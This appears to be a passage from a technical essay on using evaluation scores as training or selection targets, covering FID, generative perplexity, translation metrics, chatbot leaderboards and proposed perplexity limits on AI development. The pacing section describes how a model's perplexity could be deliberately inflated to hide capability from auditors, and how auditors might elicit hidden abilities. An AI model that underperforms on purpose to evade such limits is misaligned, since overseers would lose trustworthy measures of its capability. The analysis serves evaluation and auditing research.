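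The reference images are part of the target too. Yang and colleagues applied FD-loss to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its pictures tended to look like photographs when the reference set was 3 million photographs from the web, and took on the look of illustrations when it was 60,000 pictures made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The evidence consists of sample pictures, but it fits how the loss works, since the loss makes the output resemble the reference set whether or not that set suits the purpose.

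### Held-out checks during and after training

A distance computed with a network that is not in the loss can show when to stop training. In Gao, Zhou and colleagues' JiT-B run, the distance in CLIP features would have indicated a problem by step 75,000, while FID was still improving. The held-out network should be a different kind of network from those in the loss, so CLIP is a better choice for a model trained with Inception features than for one trained with SigLIP features. A developer who uses this distance to decide when to stop is using it to select the model, so the final comparison needs another network or human judges. If the model is meant to produce training data for a classifier, the final check should be that classifier's accuracy, which neither Yang and colleagues nor Gao, Zhou and colleagues report.

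Held-out spaces also matter when comparing a model trained on a score with one that was not. After training on three spaces, pMF-H has an FDr⁶ of 1.89, against 3.57 for BAR-L, one of the best published generators without such training. This 47% lead partly reflects the loss, which directly lowered three of the six ratios for pMF-H, including the one for MAE, which fell to 0.35, well below the 1 of real photographs. Over the other three networks, the averages are 2.69 and 3.35, a lead of 20%, and on CLIP alone the ratios are 5.77 and 5.98, a lead of 4%. pMF-H has a much clearer advantage in speed, since it makes a picture in one pass and BAR-L needs about 2,000.

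## Metrics as targets in text generation

Developers train most language models on a score they also report, which they rarely do with image generators. The score is perplexity, a rescaled version of the training loss, and it usually works well as a target when computed on real text. It is much less reliable when developers use one language model to compute the perplexity of another's output, because repetitive text can then score better than natural text.

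### Two uses of perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, and its negative natural logarithm is 4.61. Dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 1.15, so the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. If any of the four probabilities were zero, the perplexity would be infinite.

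On unseen real text, log-perplexity is a strictly proper score, so no model has a lower expected value than the true distribution. But among imperfect models, the one with the lowest perplexity may not be the most accurate. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. A second model answers 85% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. The first has a perplexity of 1.65 and the second 2.01, because perplexity heavily penalises the second model's confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that a more confident model needs a matching rise in accuracy for perplexity to select it.

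The other use is generative perplexity, which researchers often report for diffusion language models. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right. A diffusion language model typically starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Researchers usually know only a lower bound on its log-likelihood. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, explain that the gap between this bound and the true value differs between models, so the bounds are unreliable for comparing them. Researchers therefore generate text with each model and compute the text's perplexity under a separate reference model, usually GPT-2 Large.

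### Why repetition scores well

Let q be the generator's distribution and r the reference model's. Pynadath and colleagues split the score into two parts, which per token are

log(generative perplexity) = KL(q || r) + H(q)

The log loss on real text splits in a similar way, but its entropy term is the entropy of the real text, which the model cannot change. Here, H(q) is the generator's entropy, so the generator can improve its score by producing less varied text.

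Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 70% to the word "sunny" and 30% to "rainy". A generator that writes the two words in those proportions matches the reference exactly and has a generative perplexity of 1.84. A generator that always writes "sunny" gets a better score, 1.43. This would happen even if the reference model described real text perfectly.

In longer texts, repetition has the same effect. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model usually assigns a high probability to each further repetition. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) warns that overly generic text also benefits.

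### A rounding error that improved the score

By 2024, masked diffusion models, the leading type of diffusion language model, seemed to write better than autoregressive models of the same size. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced this lead to a rounding error. The diffusion models overtook the autoregressive one on generative perplexity at about 2,000 sampling steps. With close to 50,000 steps their score fell below 15, better than the 17 or so that Pynadath and colleagues take as typical of real text, but one passage generated with 50,000 steps was mostly the word "lane".

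At every step, the sampling program either leaves each blank empty or fills it with a token. It scores each option by adding a random bonus, −log(−log u), to the logarithm of the option's probability, where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the highest score. With exact arithmetic, this method picks each option with its assigned probability. But the largest 32-bit number the program can draw is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which limits the bonus to 16.6. Unlikely tokens need a very large bonus to be picked, so the limit makes them even rarer. The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, which also shifts choices towards likely tokens.

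More steps make the error worse because the chance of filling a given blank in any one step shrinks, so every token needs a larger bonus. Near the start of sampling with N steps, the error multiplies the chance of a token with probability π by roughly exp(−N/(2²⁴π)), which simplifies an exact formula in the paper. With 2,048 steps, a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 keeps 89% of its chance, while a 1-in-10,000 token keeps only 30%. With 50,000 steps, even the 1-in-1,000 token keeps only 5%.

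To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues switched to 64-bit numbers and then imposed the 32-bit limit on them. The entropy in the table measures how evenly a text uses different tokens, so it falls when a few tokens dominate.

| Arithmetic | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Each row averages only eight texts, but the differences are large, and restoring only the limit reproduced the old scores almost exactly. With correct sampling, the masked diffusion models had a generative perplexity of around 100, compared with less than 40 for the autoregressive model. Deliberately lowering the temperature improved their score, but it was still much worse than the autoregressive model's at the same entropy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that text may favour autoregressive models because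 it has a natural left-to-right order.

### How researchers now compare diffusion language models

Many researchers now report this entropy next to generative perplexity. It exposes extreme repetition, but Pynadath and colleagues found that a single pair of values for each model can still mislead. They could rank three diffusion language models in entirely different orders by changing the temperature chosen for each model between 0.875 and 1.0. None of the texts was obviously degenerate. The models' entropies differed by 0.2 to 0.8 within each comparison, which matters because lowering H(q) by 0.3 with no change in KL reduces generative perplexity by 26%.

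Their solution is to run each model at many temperatures, plot generative perplexity against entropy, and compare the curves. If two models have the same generative perplexity, the one with the higher entropy is closer to the reference model. Real web texts have an average entropy of 5.43, and most lie between about 5.2 and 5.7. By this standard, the 32-bit texts in the table above were slightly too repetitive, and the corrected ones were at the upper end of the normal range.

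Even the curves may not show which model is better. The model Duo had the best generative perplexity when entropy was matched to real text, but another model, CANDI, had the best entropy when generative perplexity was matched to real text.

The method also uses token frequencies within a text as a proxy for the full entropy H(q), but these frequencies ignore word order. For example, a generator could fill 1,024 tokens by repeating a passage of 230 different tokens about four and a half times. The measured entropy would be about 5.4, the same as for real text. If the first pass has a perplexity of 100 and the reference model assigns each repeated token a probability of 95%, the whole text has a generative perplexity of 2.9. Optimising both figures could therefore produce a model that repeats its own text.

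Many papers also report MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text. It uses a pretrained language model to turn the texts into features, groups similar texts, and compares how often each group occurs in the two sets. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) reports generative perplexity, entropy and MAUVE on the same samples and gives the temperature, which makes its comparisons much easier to judge.

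MAUVE and generative perplexity often rank samplers differently. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) found that two types of sampler had low generative perplexity but poor MAUVE. In *CaRE Compute-aware Remasking Evaluation Protocol for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one sampling strategy had worse generative perplexity than another for the same model at 64 steps (29.7 against 17.5) but better MAUVE (0.450 against 0.316). That paper emphasises that the two metrics favour different strategies at 128 steps, but this is weaker evidence because the MAUVE gap was only 0.011 and each score came from a single seed.

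*Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* argues that developers cannot "hack" MAUVE by tuning their sampling settings. This seems too optimistic, because doubling the number of steps in the *CaRE* experiments raised the second strategy's MAUVE from 0.316 to 0.612. The texts may really have improved, but a developer could clearly choose settings by MAUVE. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) warns that both scores can improve while substantial errors in the distribution remain.

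*DUEL* (2026) compared generative perplexity and MAUVE with a judge of text quality. For a model with 110 million parameters, generative perplexity agreed with the judge in only one of seven comparisons. It favoured left-to-right sampling, which produced repetitive text that the judge ranked last. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it agreed in all seven, because the sampling settings suppressed repetition. In two comparisons of the small model, MAUVE was 0.005 for every sampler, so it could not distinguish them. *DUEL* proposes returning to likelihood, calculated exactly for the sampling method used. This avoids rewarding repetition, but a good likelihood does not guarantee good samples.

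### Translating with the metric that judges the translation

Developers of translation systems have long used the same metrics to improve translations and to evaluate them. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the practice to early attempts to train language models with reinforcement learning. The rewards were scores such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Models learned to produce text with the right words, but it was not fluent. Developers reduced the problem by keeping the ordinary training loss alongside the reward, and later by using learned metrics that compare meaning.

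A learned metric is a network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Developers can use it as a reward during training or to pick the highest-scoring of many candidate translations. Metric interference occurs when they then evaluate the system with the same metric or a related one.

The earlier example of choosing the best of 100 models shows how large the effect can be. If the candidates are instead 100 translations of a sentence, and their quality and the metric's errors each have a variance of 1, the chosen translation has an expected quality 1.8 above the average. Its expected score on a second metric with the same error variance depends on how strongly the two metrics' errors are correlated.

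| Correlation between the errors | Expected score on the second metric |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated metrics) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 (related metrics) | 2.7 |
| 1 (the same metric) | 3.5 |

Now suppose a competing system produces translations with a quality of 2.2 without using either metric. Its translations are better, but they score 2.2 on a related metric, while the other system's score 2.7. Testing more sentences makes this wrong ranking look more certain, because the bias affects every sentence. Human ratings would rank the competing system first if their errors were unrelated to the metric's. Choosing translations by the average of several metrics cancels some of their errors, but then none of those metrics can be used to evaluate the translations independently.

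A metric's reliability can also depend on the language pair. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations that human raters had scored similarly. The task was to pick the translation with the higher human score, and guessing would be right half the time. CometKiwi was right 86% of the time for English to Chinese, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time for Chinese to English and for German to English. Developers have to choose between similar candidates too, so selecting translations with CometKiwi could work well into Chinese but achieve little into English.

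Large language models are also commonly used as judges, and their errors can overlap. Gehrmann asked several of them whether summaries were supported by the original articles and compared their yes-or-no answers with human labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, but the models tested were only 70% to 74% accurate. Both were therefore wrong on more than a fifth of the summaries, whereas independent errors would have coincided on less than a tenth. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since human annotators agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Still, a system trained to score well with one of these judges would probably get unfairly high scores from the other too.

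Interference can be hard to spot from a published score. Gehrmann notes that developers often use metrics to create training data for reward models but pay little attention to which metrics they use. A translation system could therefore learn from its reward model to produce translations that a metric scores highly, even if its developers never used that metric directly.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

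In all these cases, developers gain from a better score. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed the opposite use for perplexity, as a limit that developers would agree not to pass. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for making it a common measure of progress across companies. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes modern AI mostly to training ever better predictors of text and other data, since a good predictor is also a good compressor. OpenAI also gave up some commercial secrecy by publishing its own measurements in the post.

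*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes measurements of 13 models on a fixed set of unseen data from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expected major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. Under a proposed commitment, companies would not cross a common limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

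A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal refers to perplexity as a possible standard. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

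In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company by publishing its measurements and offering to work on shared ones. Kaplan called the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training. But the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

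The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan supported this objection with a composite capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

OpenAI's measurements support Kaplan's point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have permitted most of the progress between the two models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that the capabilities of open-weight models with the same perplexity rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight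 models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, limiting perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would have a reason to move more effort into reinforcement learning.

Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

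### When a developer gains by looking worse

If a rule limits how low a model's perplexity may be, a developer benefits from a higher score, and strict propriety does not prevent the developer from inflating it. A developer can make a good model score arbitrarily badly, whereas achieving a low perplexity requires building a good predictor or training on the test data.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version could still hide progress. If a rare character occurs in one token out of 200, and a developer lowers the log-probability of each such token by 20, log-perplexity rises by 20/200 = 0.1. That is enough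 to hide about eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate, while the model remains just as useful for almost every task.

Choices that aren't meant to game the score also affect it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models give a passage the same total log-probability of −100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.71, so the second appears much closer to a limit of 0.70. OpenAI employees replied that companies could easily adjust for this, for example by measuring loss per character. Without an adjustment, a developer could move away from the limit by using longer tokens.

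Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit. They consider it harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, and they expect auditors to notice flagrant cheating and tighten the rules. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If the limit were later lifted or broken, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capabilities, so Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict progress in training methods as well.

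The dispute is partly about emphasis, since Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty and proposed other measurements too. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what perplexity misses, but a limit on any of them creates the same incentive, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

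An auditor therefore has to find out how well a model could do, regardless of the score its developer reports. Larsen and colleagues suggest inspecting the training code and data and giving the model extra training to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. If a little extra training sharply lowers the model's perplexity, the original score was misleading. The method may fail if the developer chose training data whose effects are hard to undo. It may also fail if the model learned a task other than predicting the next token, because auditors might then disagree about whether the developer was cheating.

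## Deciding how far a score may settle a comparison

How much evidence a score needs behind it depends on what it will be used to decide. Stopping a run that produces grey squares requires very little, but declaring one team's method better than another's requires a great deal. An auditor who suspects a developer of making a model look worse than it is cannot take the model's reported score at face value, though few comparisons need that much suspicion.

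### What each use requires

| Use of the score | Evidence needed first | What to hold out | When to stop optimising | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for failed training | Typical scores of failed and healthy runs | Nothing | No optimisation involved | Someone who looks at the samples |
| Diagnosis | Proof that the score responds to the suspected fault | The diagnostic itself, from all tuning | No optimisation involved | A repair aimed at the fault, and its effect on the outputs |
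| Choosing settings or checkpoints | Agreement with the purpose among models about this good | A second metric and fresh reference data | When the leading candidates differ by less than chance | The held-out metric, then people for the last two or three |
| Ranking systems | Several trainings, equal tuning, and a check for shared networks | A feature network that no system used | At a budget fixed in advance | People, or results on the actual task |
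| Training loss | A starting model that already works, and a loss with several feature spaces | Two networks unlike those in the loss | When the first held-out distance stops falling | The second held-out network, and people or the task |

Alarms and diagnostics need no stopping rule. If a team starts tuning on one of them, the third row applies instead, and the team needs another metric to replace it as an alarm or diagnostic.

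A team should tune settings on the same version of the score that it will report. Dufour and colleagues tried ten learning rates on image generators of four sizes. Without guidance, the highest rate had the best average FID at every size, even though some runs at that rate failed. With guidance, the best rate was about half as high, and its lead over the two neighbouring rates was no larger than chance could explain, so further tuning among those three would only have selected lucky runs.

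Dropping candidates early is risky too. In the same study, when models differed only in their seed, their ranking after 200,000 steps had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with their ranking after 2 million.

A training loss needs two held-out networks because the first, by deciding when to stop, helps to select the model.

### Three models: an invented example

Suppose three teams have each trained one ImageNet generator. Model A has an FID of 2.10, model B 2.13 and model C 1.60. C's team used a discriminator built on a network pretrained on ImageNet.

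With a spread of 1.3% between trainings, the standard deviation at this level is about 0.027. A gap between single runs therefore has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.027, or about 0.08, to be significant at the 5% level. A and B are 0.03 apart, so they tie. If the true difference between their methods were 0.03, the teams would have to train each method about 14 times for an 80% chance of detecting it.

For a user choosing between the two finished networks, the only noise is from sampling, and its limit is about 0.02. A's FID is therefore probably lower than B's, but a difference of 1.4% is unlikely to be visible. Speed or cost would be a better reason to choose.

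C leads A by 0.50. Chance does not explain the lead, since a gap of about 0.2 would be enough to rule out chance even if the spread were 4%. The discriminator might explain the lead, because Projected FastGAN got a good FID in the same way while producing visibly distorted faces. C's FID is also below the 1.68 that real validation photographs get, and at that level a lower FID is weak evidence of better pictures.

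The easiest next step is to compute the Fréchet distance with CLIP features, provided that none of the teams used CLIP. If C's distance is 5% higher than A's, the two metrics disagree, and neither can settle the comparison because both are proxies. C's team could retrain the model with a discriminator that has never been trained on ImageNet labels, which would show how much of C's lead came from the shared network. Asking people which pictures look better takes less work and tests the models' purpose directly.

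### Running a small blind preference test

The study by Yang and colleagues is a good template, with a few changes.

1. Write a question that matches the purpose. "Which picture looks more like a real photograph?" is clearer than "Which is better?"
2. Generate the pictures with the settings that users will have, not those with the best FID, which would let the metric influence the human judgement.
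3. Use the same prompts or classes for both models and take the pictures as they come, without choosing among them. If one model is a further-trained version of the other, start both from the same noise.
4. Hide the models' names, put each model on the left or right at random, and allow ties. A tie counts as half a vote for each side, so 50% wins, 30% ties and 20% losses give a preference of 65%.
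5. Fix the number of votes in advance. A team that checks for significance five times along the way, and stops at the first positive result, has a false-positive rate of about 14% instead of 5%.

The number of votes depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. If a share p of people would choose the better model, then for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a test needs about

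n = [ (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

votes. This assumes independent votes, but one person's votes tend to be alike. If each person casts m votes and the correlation between them is r, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. The last column of the table assumes 20 votes per person and a correlation of 0.05, which makes the factor 1.95. That correlation is a guess, and a short pilot would give a better figure.

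| True preference for the better model | Independent votes | Votes at 20 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | about 90 |
| 65% | 85 | about 170 |
| 60% | 194 | about 380 |
| 55% | 783 | about 1,530 |

A study with nineteen people can detect a preference of 60% and takes each person perhaps ten minutes. Adding people helps more than adding votes per person. Yang and colleagues made six comparisons with 17 people. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had about 490 votes, or 29 per person. With the same correlation between each person's votes, those 490 are worth about 205 independent votes, which is enough to detect a preference of 60% but not one of 55%.

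In the invented example, suppose 19 people cast 380 votes on A and C, and 46% favour C. Allowing for the correlation, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 53%. This does not show that A is better, but it rules out the clear preference for C that someone might have expected from its 24% lower FID. A reasonable report would call all three models tied on realism and mention that C has the best FID. Variety would need a separate assessment, because people who see one pair of pictures at a time cannot judge it.

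### The case for ranking by score

All this checking takes work, and there is a serious argument that the field has done well without it. A shared benchmark lets a small group with no budget for human studies show that its method beats a famous one. It also makes results from different years comparable. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts nearly all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including Goodhart's law. He still thinks they worked, because they ranked models correctly even when the scores themselves meant little.

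The best evidence comes from image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs. They took them from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and had them labelled with the same instructions. Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed. The accuracies followed a straight line:

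new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scored 70% on the old set would be expected to score 57.5% on the new one, and a classifier that scored 80% would be expected to score 68.6%, so the 10-point lead would grow to 11.1 points.

Researchers had tuned classifiers on the old test set for years. If this had inflated the scores, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most on the new photographs. They lost slightly less than the earlier models. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were a little harder. Ten years of competition on one public test set had distorted the ranking surprisingly little.

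Hardt adds that ImageNet rankings carry over to quite different data. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet only in size, and trained the main classifiers of the period on it from scratch. The classifiers ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of a classifier's error rate on other data, but much stronger evidence of which of two classifiers is better.

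Even here, the ranking did not always hold when scores were close. The classifier that came first on the old test set came third on the new one, and the one that came fourth moved to first. Their scores were 0.4 points apart on the old set, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

### Whether the defence carries over to FID

A classifier's accuracy is close to what its users want, but generative models have no such gold standard, as Aiyer and colleagues point out. Recht and colleagues applied the same measure to new photographs. For a proxy such as FID, the harder test is whether the ranking stays the same under a different measure.

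Yang and colleagues published scores for existing generators that allow a rough check of FID against FDr⁶, their average over six feature spaces. Thirteen of these generators build up a compressed image over many steps. Among them, 77 pairs have different FIDs, and FDr⁶ ranks 65 of those pairs in the same order. That agreement is respectable, but some of it is built in because Inception, the feature space FID uses, is one of the six.

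Drift-L, a different kind of generator, makes an image in one step. Its two versions have FIDs of 1.43 and 1.53, better than six of the other 13 models. But their FDr⁶ scores of 10.5 and 10.9 are worse than those of all 13, the worst of which scores 8.4. FDr⁶ is also a proxy and may underrate Drift-L, but someone who ranked all 15 models by FID alone would not see how much the order depends on the metric.

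FID rankings can also change with the dataset, and more dramatically than the ImageNet classifiers' rankings did. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven kinds of GAN on four datasets. WGAN GP was clearly the best on celebrity faces, with an average FID of 30.0 against 38.9 for the next best, but the worst on handwritten digits, at 20.3 against 6.7 for the best.

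The defence therefore holds for FID in a narrower form. A ranking is fairly reliable among similar systems on the same data, when the gaps are much larger than chance would explain. Rankings across different kinds of generator are much less reliable, though these comparisons usually get the most attention.

### Equal tuning budgets

Lucic and colleagues were mainly interested in how a GAN's best FID depends on the number of settings combinations its developers try. They gave each GAN the same network architecture and tried 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. Nearly all the GANs reached similar FIDs with enough combinations, but no comparison was statistically significant with only a few.

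To see the effect of unequal budgets, suppose method X has an average FID of 10.0 over all reasonable settings, method Y averages 10.5, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

| Settings tried | Expected best FID of X | Expected best FID of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 8.3 |

X is better at either budget. But if Y's developers try 50 settings for Y and only five for X, they will report 8.3 for Y against 8.8 for X and may sincerely believe they have made progress.

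Lucic and colleagues say that reporting only the lowest FID is meaningless. They propose a curve showing the lowest FID a team could expect for each budget. To estimate it, they drew k of the 100 runs at random, noted the lowest FID, and repeated this 5,000 times for each k. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) later made the simulation more realistic by using part of the budget to test settings that earlier papers had recommended.

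The original experiments took almost seven GPU-years, which few teams could spare. But a team that has tuned its model already has the runs it needs for its own curve, so the only extra work is tuning the competitor equally well. If that would take too much compute, the team can still report how many settings it tried for each method, so that readers can tell whether the amount of tuning was comparable.

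### Selection on a chatbot leaderboard

Leaderboards with human judges have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so 100 points correspond to 64% and 10 points to 51.4%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing which to release. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.) To measure the advantage of testing several versions, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two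 different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. It estimated the gain from choosing among 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and expected that gain to fade as new votes came in. It also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulation, which produced much larger gains, used an arbitrary amount of variation. That criticism is fair, and their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

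The result for the two copies supports both sides. Their margins of about 21 points imply a standard deviation of nearly 11, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. For the same reason, a company that entered one model twice and kept the higher score could expect to gain 6 points without improving the model. With 27 entries it could expect to gain 21. As LMArena argued, new votes on the released model remove this advantage.

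They do not remove the rest of the advantage. The 27 versions presumably differed, and the one that wins the most votes really is better at winning votes. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. That would be right if votes on short conversations measured exactly what users needed, but they are a proxy, so a company with 27 attempts will rank above an equally good one with a single attempt. The operators also overlooked this in an earlier reply, which said that they publish a score only for the released version. The software developer Willison wrote that the reply disappointed him because it skipped over the paper's point.

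Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, for example three at a time. The operators have adopted neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, still allows several private versions and sends their results only to the developer. It marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, and it requires developers who launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. The rules remove most of the luck from the scores, but developers still get unequal numbers of attempts.

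### Averaging several metrics

Every metric has blind spots, and averaging several metrics helps against exploits that work on only one feature space. FDr⁶, for example, exposed the generator that Yang and colleagues had pushed to an absurdly high Inception Score.

An average can also hide differences that matter. The table shows two versions of one generator, each trained on the Fréchet distance in a single feature space. The figures are ratios to the values for real validation photographs, so lower is better.

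| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average (FDr⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |

The averages are nearly equal, though the first version is three times as good on Inception and the second is clearly better on CLIP. A geometric mean, which treats halving any ratio as equally valuable, instead gives 4.0 for the first version and 5.8 for the second. Neither mean is the correct one, and choosing between them means deciding how much each feature space counts.

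Some averages depend on which other models are included. Hardt warns that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top. This can happen when a benchmark rescales each metric so that the best model gets 0 and the worst gets 1.

| Model | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Average without W | Average with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
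| V | 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| W | 5 | 50 | – | 1.00 |

Y ranks first until W is added to the comparison. W scores so badly on metric 2 that it almost erases the differences among the other models on that metric, and X moves into first place although neither X nor Y has changed. FDr⁶ avoids this particular fault because it divides by the score of real photographs, which stays the same whichever models are compared.

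Any average over feature spaces can still be optimised. Training on only three of the six spaces in FDr⁶ lowered it sharply. Yang and colleagues ran their preference study partly because they worried that they had found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric". They also suspect that all six networks miss some visible faults. An average is sensible to monitor during development, but the final comparison should use a measure that isn't part of it.

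### Rotating metrics, limiting submissions and reporting profiles

Benchmark organisers can also reduce the pressure on a score by changing the metric every year or so. Developers then have less time to exploit any one metric, provided they cannot guess the next. But scores from different years are no longer comparable, and comparability is the best argument for having a benchmark. Organisers can restore it by scoring old models again, as Yang and colleagues did when they generated 50,000 new images from each published generator. This works only for models that are still available.

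Limiting submissions directly reduces how much a developer can gain by picking the best of many scores. With the margins in the Arena experiment, a developer choosing among three identical entries would gain about 9 points by luck, compared with 21 for 27 entries. A limit also narrows the differences in real search effort. But it requires something that developers cannot reproduce themselves, such as secret test questions or a crowd of voters. FID uses public photographs and code, so a team can compute it a thousand times before submitting anything.

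For image generators, a profile that lists a few figures side by side is usually better than a single rank. The figures might be FID, a distance in a held-out feature space, precision, recall, human preference and the time per image. Readers who need varied training data can look at recall, and those who need one good picture can look at precision. Organisers should fix the columns in advance, or each team will choose the ones that make its model look best. They should also print the margin of error next to each figure and allow ties.

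A profile does not always show which model is best. A developer who can ship only one must still decide which column matters most, and should do so before seeing the results. In the invented example, a team that needed realistic pictures and had chosen human preference as the deciding column would treat A and C as equal and take whichever ran faster.
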